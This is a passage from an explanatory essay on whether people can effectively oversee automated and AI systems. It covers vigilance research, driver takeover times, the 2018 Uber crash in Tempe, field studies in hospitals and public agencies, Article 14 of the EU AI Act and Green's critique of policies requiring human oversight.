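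To find out whether such training works, researchers would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of overseers, then test everyone on outputs with and without errors. If every output contained an error, an overseer who distrusted them all would appear skilled. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught would take about 385 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. With three planted errors per doctor, as in the trials above, that means almost 130 doctors in each group, and more if some doctors are consistently better than others.

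Overseers would also need to repeat their training when a developer replaces the model, because the list of its weaknesses may no longer be correct. An overseer who learned the old list might concentrate on the wrong cases. A hospital could update its test cases with the errors it finds in routine monitoring, and the same cases would give its radiologists regular practice in reading scans without the model.

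## Can the operator stay attentive and step in before harm is done?

An overseer who can recognise an error may still recognise it too late. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the system needs time to respond. She can prevent the harm only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(response) < t(harm)

where t(harm) runs from the first sign she could have perceived to the harm itself. Saving time on one step is no help if another uses up the budget.

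*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Notre-Dame fire in April 2019. The fire alarm, which used no AI, detected the fire and sent the word "fire" to a monitoring office, without an exact location. The employee there, on his third day in the job, had to phone a guard to climb to the attic and check. The climb took six minutes by the right stairs, but the guard went up the wrong ones, to the attic of the building next door. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade and couldn't reach him. More than 30 minutes passed between the alarm and the call to the brigade, nearly all of it spent understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

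An overseer also has to divide her time among cases. If she receives 300 alerts in an eight-hour shift, she has 96 seconds for each, provided she takes no breaks and does no other work. With an hour of breaks and half an hour of other work, she has 78. Alerts also don't arrive evenly, so some have to wait. If they arrive at random and each takes her s seconds, queueing theory gives the average wait as

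wait = s · ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of her time she spends on alerts. If she works the full eight hours and each alert takes 60 seconds, the average wait is 50 seconds. At 80 seconds per alert, it is 200 seconds, even though 80 is still less than 96. A schedule that looks feasible on average can therefore fail for any alert that needs an answer within a minute or two.

### What long monitoring does to attention

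During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they kept watch, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. He later reproduced the decline in the laboratory. People watching a clock hand for rare irregular movements detected fewer of them as time went on, as *Beyond detection rate* recounts. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years.

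In signal detection theory, a tired observer might miss more signals because they lose sensitivity or because they adopt a stricter criterion. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) dates this distinction to the early 1960s. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, describes a recent argument that much of the decline in detection is a change of criterion driven by motivation and effort.

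The difference matters for oversight. Suppose the overseer from the earlier examples checks 10,000 outputs of a model that is wrong 5% of the time, and the share of errors she catches falls from 60% to 40% during a shift.

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors left in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 60% | 5% | 675 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 40% | 1.6% | 450 |
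| Later, with lower sensitivity | 40% | 5% | 775 |

An employer who tracked only the operator's hit rate would see the same decline whether she had become less sensitive to the model's errors or stricter about when to override it. The stricter criterion reduces her total number of mistakes, but if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, both changes increase the total harm. Breaks might restore her sensitivity, while a reminder of how harmful a missed error is might be enough to correct her criterion.

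People also watch a system less closely when it is usually right. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people several simulated tasks to do at once and automated one of them. Participants missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. The US National Transportation Safety Board cites this experiment and evidence from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It concludes that such complacency is weaker in simple tasks and stronger when a system rarely fails, which adds to the effect of rare errors described earlier. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter on medical devices, gives the example of a car that steers itself but needs constant supervision. The car might drive 100,000 km before an accident, and by then the driver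 may trust it too much to be watching.

An operator who only watches may also lose track of the situation. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task and then let the automation fail. People who had handed over the decisions were slower to decide after the failure and had understood less of what was going on. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from active to passive processing, since people who kept more control over the decisions lost less understanding. If they are right, making an operator look at the screen is not enough, because she may see everything without working out what it means.

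### How long drivers take to take over

The best measurements of how long people need to step in come from automated driving. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself until it reaches its limits and then asks the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and measured takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Drivers put their hands back on the wheel about equally fast in different situations, probably by reflex, but the time until they consciously control the car varies more.

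In 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In 520 cases from the research literature, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. At 45 mph, a car travels about 180 feet in 2.72 seconds and a quarter of a mile in 19.79. Researchers widely use driving simulators, but simulator results can differ substantially from those in real cars.

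Averages are a poor basis for a time budget because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers take 2 seconds each and the tenth takes 9, the average is 2.7 seconds. A budget of 5 seconds is nearly twice that average but still too short for one driver in ten.

Side tasks lengthen takeover times, especially when they are mentally demanding. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports that tasks drivers have to look at slow them down, while tasks they only listen to make little difference. Studies disagree about the effect of age. Drivers also take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of warning. If a car gives 8 seconds of warning instead of 5, the driver takes 0.6 to 0.9 seconds longer to act but still has over 2 more seconds to spare.

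Liang and colleagues found that very short time budgets lead drivers to overreact, while very long ones add little benefit and may make the request to take over look like a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. That seems better than one fixed budget, but a prediction that is too short would again leave the slowest drivers without enough time.

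All these figures start from a request to take over. If the car doesn't detect that it is failing, it sends no request, and the driver has to notice the danger herself.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data and cameras.

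| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What it told the operator | The operator's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle outside the car's path | Nothing | She has just looked down. The car is leaving a curve, so even an attentive driver might not see Herzberg yet |
| 5.2 to 4.2 | An unknown object, then a vehicle, both standing still | Nothing | Looking down |
| 3.9 | A vehicle travelling in the next lane | Nothing | The road is now straight, and an attentive driver could see Herzberg 243 feet ahead |
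| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Nothing | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling in the next lane | Nothing | Looking down, with little time left to stop |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, which the car plans to steer around | Nothing | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path and an emergency | Nothing, while the software holds back braking for one second | She looks up about 1 second before impact |
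| 0.2 | A collision it can't avoid within its braking limits | A sound, as it plans a gradual slowdown | About 12 feet remain |
| 0.02 | The operator's hands on the wheel | | She starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

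Uber had the software delay hard braking for one second because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software didn't use it to reduce the impact.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly. Nobody could have stopped the car after the sound, but the operator's job was to watch the road, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to brake. The 2-second figure looks cautious, because the car needed about 73 feet to stop at full braking. An operator who first saw Herzberg from 243 feet could have waited about 2.6 seconds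 before braking and still stopped in time, if the brakes worked at once.

This operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times, and seeing the system work so often may well have made watching seem unnecessary.

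Volvo's safety system could have given the operator more time, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. With no driver input, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but an independent track test also found that a standard Volvo avoided the dummy pedestrian or slowed sharply. The automatic braking mattered more than the warning, which alone would have left a driver little more than a second to start braking, less than many drivers need.

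Until about five months before the crash, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. Uber removed that position after installing a tablet that made recording easier, and could then put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had to do both jobs, with nobody beside her to notice the phone.

### Watching the operator and helping from a distance

Uber already had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. They fired nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash.

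After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts the person in the driver's seat after several seconds of looking away and sends a report to a supervisor. If such a system had sounded an alert three seconds into the operator's last glance away from the road, she would have had between one and two seconds to find Herzberg and brake. The system would probably have helped more by exposing her phone use earlier in the trip. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB had recommended that six car manufacturers improve how they monitor drivers' attention. The NTSB says only that Uber's changes begin to address the problem. A camera that tracks gaze cannot detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it.

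A company can also have each operator help several cars from a remote centre. This takes fewer staff, but it adds transmission delay and the time the operator needs to understand a scene she hasn't been following. Suppose her cars together send ten requests an hour at random times, and each takes her two minutes. She is busy a third of the time, so about one request in three has to wait. The wait is acceptable if the car has stopped safely in front of a blocked road, but a car four seconds away from a pedestrian has to brake without her help.

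### Handing over control

A transfer of control can fail because the system releases control before the operator is ready, or because the operator believes she has control when she doesn't. ISO/IEC ask designers to keep the time, energy and complexity of a transfer within reasonable limits and to reduce uncertainty for both the system and the operator.

The Uber vehicle gave its operator more warning of planned transfers of control than of sudden ones. Before it left its mapped area, it sounded an early alert. If the operator didn't respond, it sounded another and began to slow down. After a sudden fault, it sounded an alert only as it disengaged. About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator responded to a disengagement alert within 3 seconds, so she could evidently take over quickly when alerted.

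Staying ready to take control also put demands on operators when nothing went wrong. Steering, braking or accelerating would end automated driving, so Uber told its operators to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. Chiodo and colleagues call this expectation unrealistic. The posture saves a fraction of a second in an emergency, but it may be too tiring to hold for a whole shift.

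ISO/IEC use "span of control" to mean the set of control points that someone can use for a particular purpose, whereas in management it usually means the number of people a supervisor is responsible for. The Tempe operator had the wheel, the pedals and a knob that switched the system off, which gave her enough control to avoid a collision. She couldn't correct the software's classification of an object or cancel its one-second delay. Oversight weakens when an operator has more vehicles to watch or fewer controls to use, but the two problems need different remedies.

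### When stopping is dangerous

A stop button is useful only if the system is safe once it stops. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash its operator wanted to prevent, and a surgical robot that freezes may leave an instrument inside the patient. For such systems, designers need to provide an action that leads to a safe state, such as pulling over or withdrawing the instrument, and that action also has to fit into the time budget. Some effects can't be reversed. ISO/IEC single out manufacturing and materials processing, where stopping a machine doesn't restore what it has already cut or melted.

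Uber had a real reason to worry about unnecessary braking. In the 18 months or so before the Tempe crash, its automated test vehicles were in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking. Stopping is worth the risk if

p · harm of continuing > q · harm from stopping

where p is the chance that continuing leads to a collision that stopping would prevent, and q is the chance that the stop causes an accident. Suppose that one emergency stop in 50 causes a rear-end collision and that hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad. Braking is then right whenever the chance of hitting someone exceeds 1 in 5,000. On these invented figures, even a system with a great many false alarms should brake for a possible pedestrian.

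For some tasks, people are too slow or too poorly informed to intervene safely. RAPS argues that a machine-learning robot for eye surgery may be safer without a human in the loop, because the operator cannot sense enough or decide fast enough. People would instead supervise the robot by reviewing results for individual patients and groups of patients. During the operation, the patient would depend on the robot and whatever limits its designers built in.

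### Permission to act and the moral crumple zone

An operator who sees the danger in time and has a safe way to intervene may still hesitate if she needs a manager's approval or fears blame for an unnecessary stop. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. Such a rule leaves the operator less time to act. On the figures above, most justified emergency stops would also look unnecessary afterwards. An employer who wants early intervention therefore has to authorize it in advance and protect people who act in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

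An operator can also be blamed for failing to intervene. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, so Chiodo and colleagues' statement that it escaped all legal liability is too strong if it means that the company faced no claim.

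Chiodo and colleagues connect the case with the "moral crumple zone", an idea Madeleine Clare Elish published in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure. This protects the technology, which may stay in use with its faults uncorrected. The operator then has a duty without the influence to match it, a problem Douer and Meyer warned about.

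Chiodo and colleagues define "influence" by treating a person in the loop as someone the program consults during a computation. A consultation counts as real only if her answer can lead to different results, and an emergency stop doesn't count as a result. If she can only stop the program or let it run, they call her role trivial monitoring, which is how they classify the Tempe operator's role. They argue that the law should require companies to give people more say than that. They acknowledge that when a person interacts with a system many times, it is harder to establish afterwards whose contribution caused a failure.

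The definition covers whether someone shapes a system's decisions, but it is a poor measure of whether she can prevent harm. The Tempe operator couldn't change how the software classified Herzberg, but braking in time would probably have saved Herzberg's life. The operator is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she had the means to prevent the death and had broken a rule she knew about. An operator who had been watching properly and glanced at a mirror at the wrong moment would be a much clearer example.

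Uber still bears some responsibility, because its decisions made a lapse both more likely and more dangerous. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could divide responsibility, as British courts did for workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. An employer responsible for 30% of a worker's exposure had to pay 30% of the damages, even though nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. This approach would be harder to apply to AI. Years of exposure can be measured, but a court would have no comparable way to divide responsibility for the Tempe crash between a phone, a missing colleague and a one-second delay in braking.

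## What have field studies in hospitals and public agencies found?

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because the car had recorded what the software detected and where the operator looked. Hospitals and public agencies seldom keep such complete records, so researchers who study oversight there rely mostly on logs of overrides, interviews with staff, and comparisons between cases handled with and without the system. When staff in these studies caught errors, they usually had information that the system lacked.

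### Breast screening in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her for further tests. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could choose whether to use viewing software with AI from the company Vara. At least one of the two readers used it for 260,739 women.

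The software tagged examinations that looked clearly unsuspicious as "normal". When it rated an examination as highly suspicious, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then read the images as unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider. She therefore judged the images herself before seeing the alert, as in the cognitive forcing designs described earlier.

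| | Alerts shown after a reader saw nothing suspicious | Examinations tagged "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,233 | 154,891 |
| Radiologists disagreed with the AI | 1,156 alerts rejected | 8,032 sent to a conference |
| Women recalled | 541, after accepted alerts | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204, after accepted alerts | 20 |

Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader could have caught some of them. More than a third of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, so radiologists seem to have chosen well among the alerts.

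Overruling the "normal" tag was much less productive, leading to 95 recalls for every cancer found. By the earlier condition for benefit, it was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as a needless recall. Many people would accept that ratio, but the value of oversight depends heavily on how bad one considers each kind of error.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same number of women. They also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software (instead of 17.6%), and radiologists would have recalled 15% fewer women (instead of 2.5%).

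The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged "normal", compared with 2.3 in the control group, where neither reader used the AI viewer. But they recalled slightly more of these women than the control group did, which doesn't suggest carelessness. The cancer rates are based on only 45 cancers, and the groups differed in other ways.

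They differed partly because some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. Some of the researchers worked for Vara. As for the three conditions for oversight, radiologists could see the AI's assessment and were free to reject it, but nobody yet knew whether they had judged the 1,156 rejected alerts correctly. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check after two to three years, when cancers missed at screening would have had time to appear.

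### Output that staff ignore

Overseers can also stop paying attention to a tool. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, studied a large public hospital in Brisbane as it introduced a commercial tool that marks possible problems on chest CT scans. They held 43 interviews with radiologists and radiographers: 16 before the hospital introduced the tool, 9 during the eight-week rollout, and 18 after the tool was in routine use.

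The problems here began when radiologists tried to observe the tool's output. It produced so many extra images and tables that some radiologists stopped looking at them. Its results were not always available, and one consultant held reports back for hours in case more arrived. Another found that the tool's marks hid details, so he went back to the ordinary scan to work out what they meant. False alarms were a further problem. One consultant complained that the tool had circled faeces in the bowel, and another said of the output, "I usually ignore it."

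Others found it useful as a final check after their own reading, especially on complicated scans. Naicker and colleagues counted 33 factors that helped adoption in the last phase, up from 18 before the rollout, but the number of barriers also rose, from 56 to 82. Because these totals depend on how many people are interviewed, the rate per interview is a better comparison. There were 3.5 barriers per interview before the rollout, 6.1 during it and 4.6 afterwards, which suggests that people partly adapted.

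The hospital had prepared its staff poorly. One trainee remembered only one meeting about the tool. Before the rollout, a consultant said he knew of no way to report problems with the department's digital systems. Without one, staff who notice a model's errors can't report them to anyone able to correct it. A 2021 trial with four radiologists had left a good impression but evidently did not prepare the department for routine use. The interviews can't show whether ignoring the tool harmed patients, because nobody checked how often the ignored marks were right.

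*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports similar complaints from a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. Twenty-two agreed that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits of a tool for detecting brain bleeds, and only about one in ten said the tool made them faster. They were much more willing to trust the AI when it agreed with them than when it didn't. If a radiologist trusts the tool only when it agrees with her, it may reassure her but can't correct her mistakes.

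Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed three diagnostic uses of AI in radiology. Doctors who couldn't reconcile the AI's result with their own either ignored it or deferred to it, without judging which result was wrong. They could see the AI's output and overrule it, but they had no way to make that judgment.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes Thai clinics where nurses had difficulty intervening in a system's decisions. The nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system looked for damage caused by diabetes. It refused to assess poor-quality photographs, which were common because some clinics had bad lighting. The nurses then had to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even when they thought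 they could see that the eye was healthy.

An organisation can reduce how often staff ignore a tool's output. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated a tool used by Penda, a provider of primary care in Kenya. In this case the AI checks the clinician's work, rather than the reverse, and shows a red alert if it detects a serious problem. At first, clinicians left 35% to 40% of red alerts unresolved, about the same as in a comparison group without the tool. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began actively promoting its use, the share fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%.

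Treatment errors were 12.7% lower with the tool in the main period (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%). During the earlier introductory period, the difference was 4.3% and could have been due to chance. Because Penda changed both the tool and the way it promoted the tool, it is unclear from the study which change mattered more. Clinicians can also clear an alert without correcting a real error, so the fall in treatment errors is the more important result.

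### A faulty score on a child-welfare hotline

Researchers can rarely observe what staff do with an output known to be wrong, because nobody would deliberately give staff false information about a child in danger. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a study possible. Call workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect should be investigated. Since August 2016, a model has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on predictions of whether authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. If the predicted risk of removal scores 18 or more, an investigation is labelled "mandatory", though a worker can still decide against it with a supervisor's approval.

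The county later discovered that its database had returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, which made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

| Score shown to the worker | Share of reports investigated |
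|---|---|
| 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15, when the score was correct or too high | About 30% |
| In the mandatory range, all reports | 66% |
| In the mandatory range by mistake | 57% |

Workers paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after introducing it, but the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score was in the mandatory range. Yet workers often departed from the score when it was too low. Reports that belonged in the mandatory range had about the same chance of being investigated even when the score shown was more than 12 points too low.

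The corrected score is only a prediction, so the workers' agreement with it doesn't prove they were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after the investigations. When the score shown was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, more than half of the investigated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% for other reports with the same scores. This is good evidence that the workers had picked out families who needed help.

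Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They decided against an investigation in 43% of the reports wrongly shown as mandatory, and in 34% of all reports shown as mandatory. The difference is in the right direction but modest. Having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides, and workers may also prefer a needless investigation to missing a child in danger.

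The workers could correct low scores because they had heard the call and could open the records themselves. If the model had received a zero for a family's past contact with the authorities, the worker could still see that contact. All the workers had also learned to decide without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who start the job with the tool would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same worry about lost practice among industrial operators.

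The workers could reach a sensible decision from the call and the records without realising that the model's score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the model's inputs might have helped workers discover the fault, but might also have led them to trust the displayed inputs and stop checking the originals. This fault was also easier for an overseer to correct for than some others, because the correct information was on another screen. An overseer has no such screen to consult when a model makes a bad prediction from correct inputs.

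Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, later interviewed and observed workers who used the tool. Workers drew on details of the call that the model didn't have, but they also felt organisational pressure over how they used the score. Some saw a mismatch between what the model predicted and what they had to decide. A worker may want to know whether a child is safe now, whereas the model predicts events over a much longer period. She can therefore have good reason to depart from an accurate score, and her decision would look the same in a log as one that corrected a model error.

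### Judges who override

Judges have as much authority to intervene as any overseer, but their overrides don't necessarily improve the results. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score for each defendant. The gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants grew after judges began receiving the scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

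The judges may have known things about individual defendants that the score left out, so the study doesn't prove that any particular override was wrong. But it shows that a score that applies the same rule to everyone can still lead to unequal treatment if people choose when to follow it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such effect in Allegheny County, where the rate of investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county introduced the tool.

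Another study they cite used mistakes that people, rather than a model, had made in Maryland sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The Allegheny workers were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. In both places, an average rate of caught errors would hide the fact that overseers caught errors in one direction more than in the other.

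### Authority that exists only on paper

Staff may have the formal power to override a system and still be unable to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Polish job centres that used a profiling system between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they could get. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also found it hard to judge from the display whether a result suited the person they were advising.

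In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to review these notices, but many passed them on without checking them properly. Management set targets for the number of notices rather than their accuracy. Robodebt used data matching rather than machine learning, but a better model would not have changed the staff's incentives.

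EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Sterz and colleagues would say that these overseers lacked fitting intentions, although they may have been doing what they thought their employers wanted.

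### What field studies cannot show

A log records every override but not the errors that staff let pass. For a model with error rate e, the share of outputs that overseers override is

override rate = eH + (1 − e)F

where H and F are again the shares of wrong and correct outputs that they reject. Suppose a model that makes yes-or-no decisions is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override 8% of its outputs. They may have rejected 60% of the wrong outputs and about 2% of the correct ones, which lowers the error rate to 6%. Or they may have picked 8% of the outputs at random, which raises it to 16.4%. The log would look the same.

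Follow-up can reveal some of the missing errors, but often only for one of the two possible decisions. Allegheny County learns whether a family needed help if it investigates. If it doesn't, it learns of a mistake only if something happens later and someone reports it. Researchers in the German study will learn whether many of the rejected alerts were correct, because missed cancers grow. Researchers found the cases that the Epic Sepsis Model missed by examining the records of every hospital stay, including those without an alert.

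Hospitals and agencies that admit researchers may also differ from those that don't. De-Arteaga and colleagues thank Allegheny County for disclosing its fault and note that such openness is uncommon. An agency that discloses errors may well treat its overseers better too, so results from there could make oversight look better than it is at agencies in general. Famous failures bias the evidence in the other direction. Robodebt became known because it did so much harm, and journalists and investigators would not have looked into an uneventful success.

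The systems and people also change during a study. Vara updated its software ten times during the German study, including three updates to the AI models. In Brisbane, staff rotated so much that only 9 people took part in more than one phase, so some of the change in attitudes may be due to interviewing different people. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems by controlling the system's errors and assigning people at random, but their participants know that their answers won't affect a real child or patient.

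### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns the conditions for oversight into legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would fall into this class. It includes AI that serves as a safety component of certain products, and AI used for listed purposes in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

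- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

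Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the law mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also contribute to it. In the Polish job centres, for example, a better display might have helped the advisers, but no software company could have lightened their workload or stopped their managers from forbidding changes.

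Laux and Ruschemeier argue that one can plausibly read Article 26 as requiring deployers to address automation bias too. They also fear that providers will treat their own duty as merely one to inform, and add a warning to the manual. A provider could have an incentive to make overseers reject too much, since the Act mentions excessive trust in a system but not excessive distrust. In signal detection terms, that would change the overseers' criterion without making them better at recognising errors.

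In court, a single decision would rarely prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the records that the Act requires. For example, time stamps might show that an overseer approved decisions faster than anyone could have read the files. But an overseer who spent ten minutes on a file may still have followed the system blindly.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems used for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

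### Green's objection to such rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches is likely to work.

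An organization can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Giving that person discretion often makes the results worse, because people are poor at judging which outputs to override. Besides the research on judges, Green cites London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition and judged them correct three times as often as they were. The documents that call for meaningful oversight don't define it, but they suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and avoid relying on it too much. However, people with the power to disagree often use it badly, explanations have not made them better at finding errors, and automation bias persists even after training.

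Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight does harm by making a faulty system acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but it allowed judges to consult the score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show it to judges if it may not change any.

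Human oversight also shifts blame from leaders and vendors to the staff who use a system. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a wrong facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility than the detectives, because they had chosen to use such a system. As in other moral crumple zones, the human operators were blamed for the system's failure, but here leaders could also cite human review as a safeguard before anything went wrong.

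The argument that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny workers overrode many errors. They had information the model had missed, whereas a judge who doubts a risk score often has to make the same uncertain prediction about a person's future. The later review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people improved on the AI when they were better at the task themselves. Green's definition of oversight covers only a person's judgement during a particular decision, so the argument doesn't apply to someone who monitors a month of results and can have the system withdrawn.

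The argument about legitimacy requires only that an agency can introduce a system by promising human review without showing that its own reviewers catch errors. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Staff could pass such a test by overriding the algorithm at random, which would make the results worse. Green proposes improving an algorithm that needs constant correction or no longer using it.

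### Mistaken assumptions and proposals for testing

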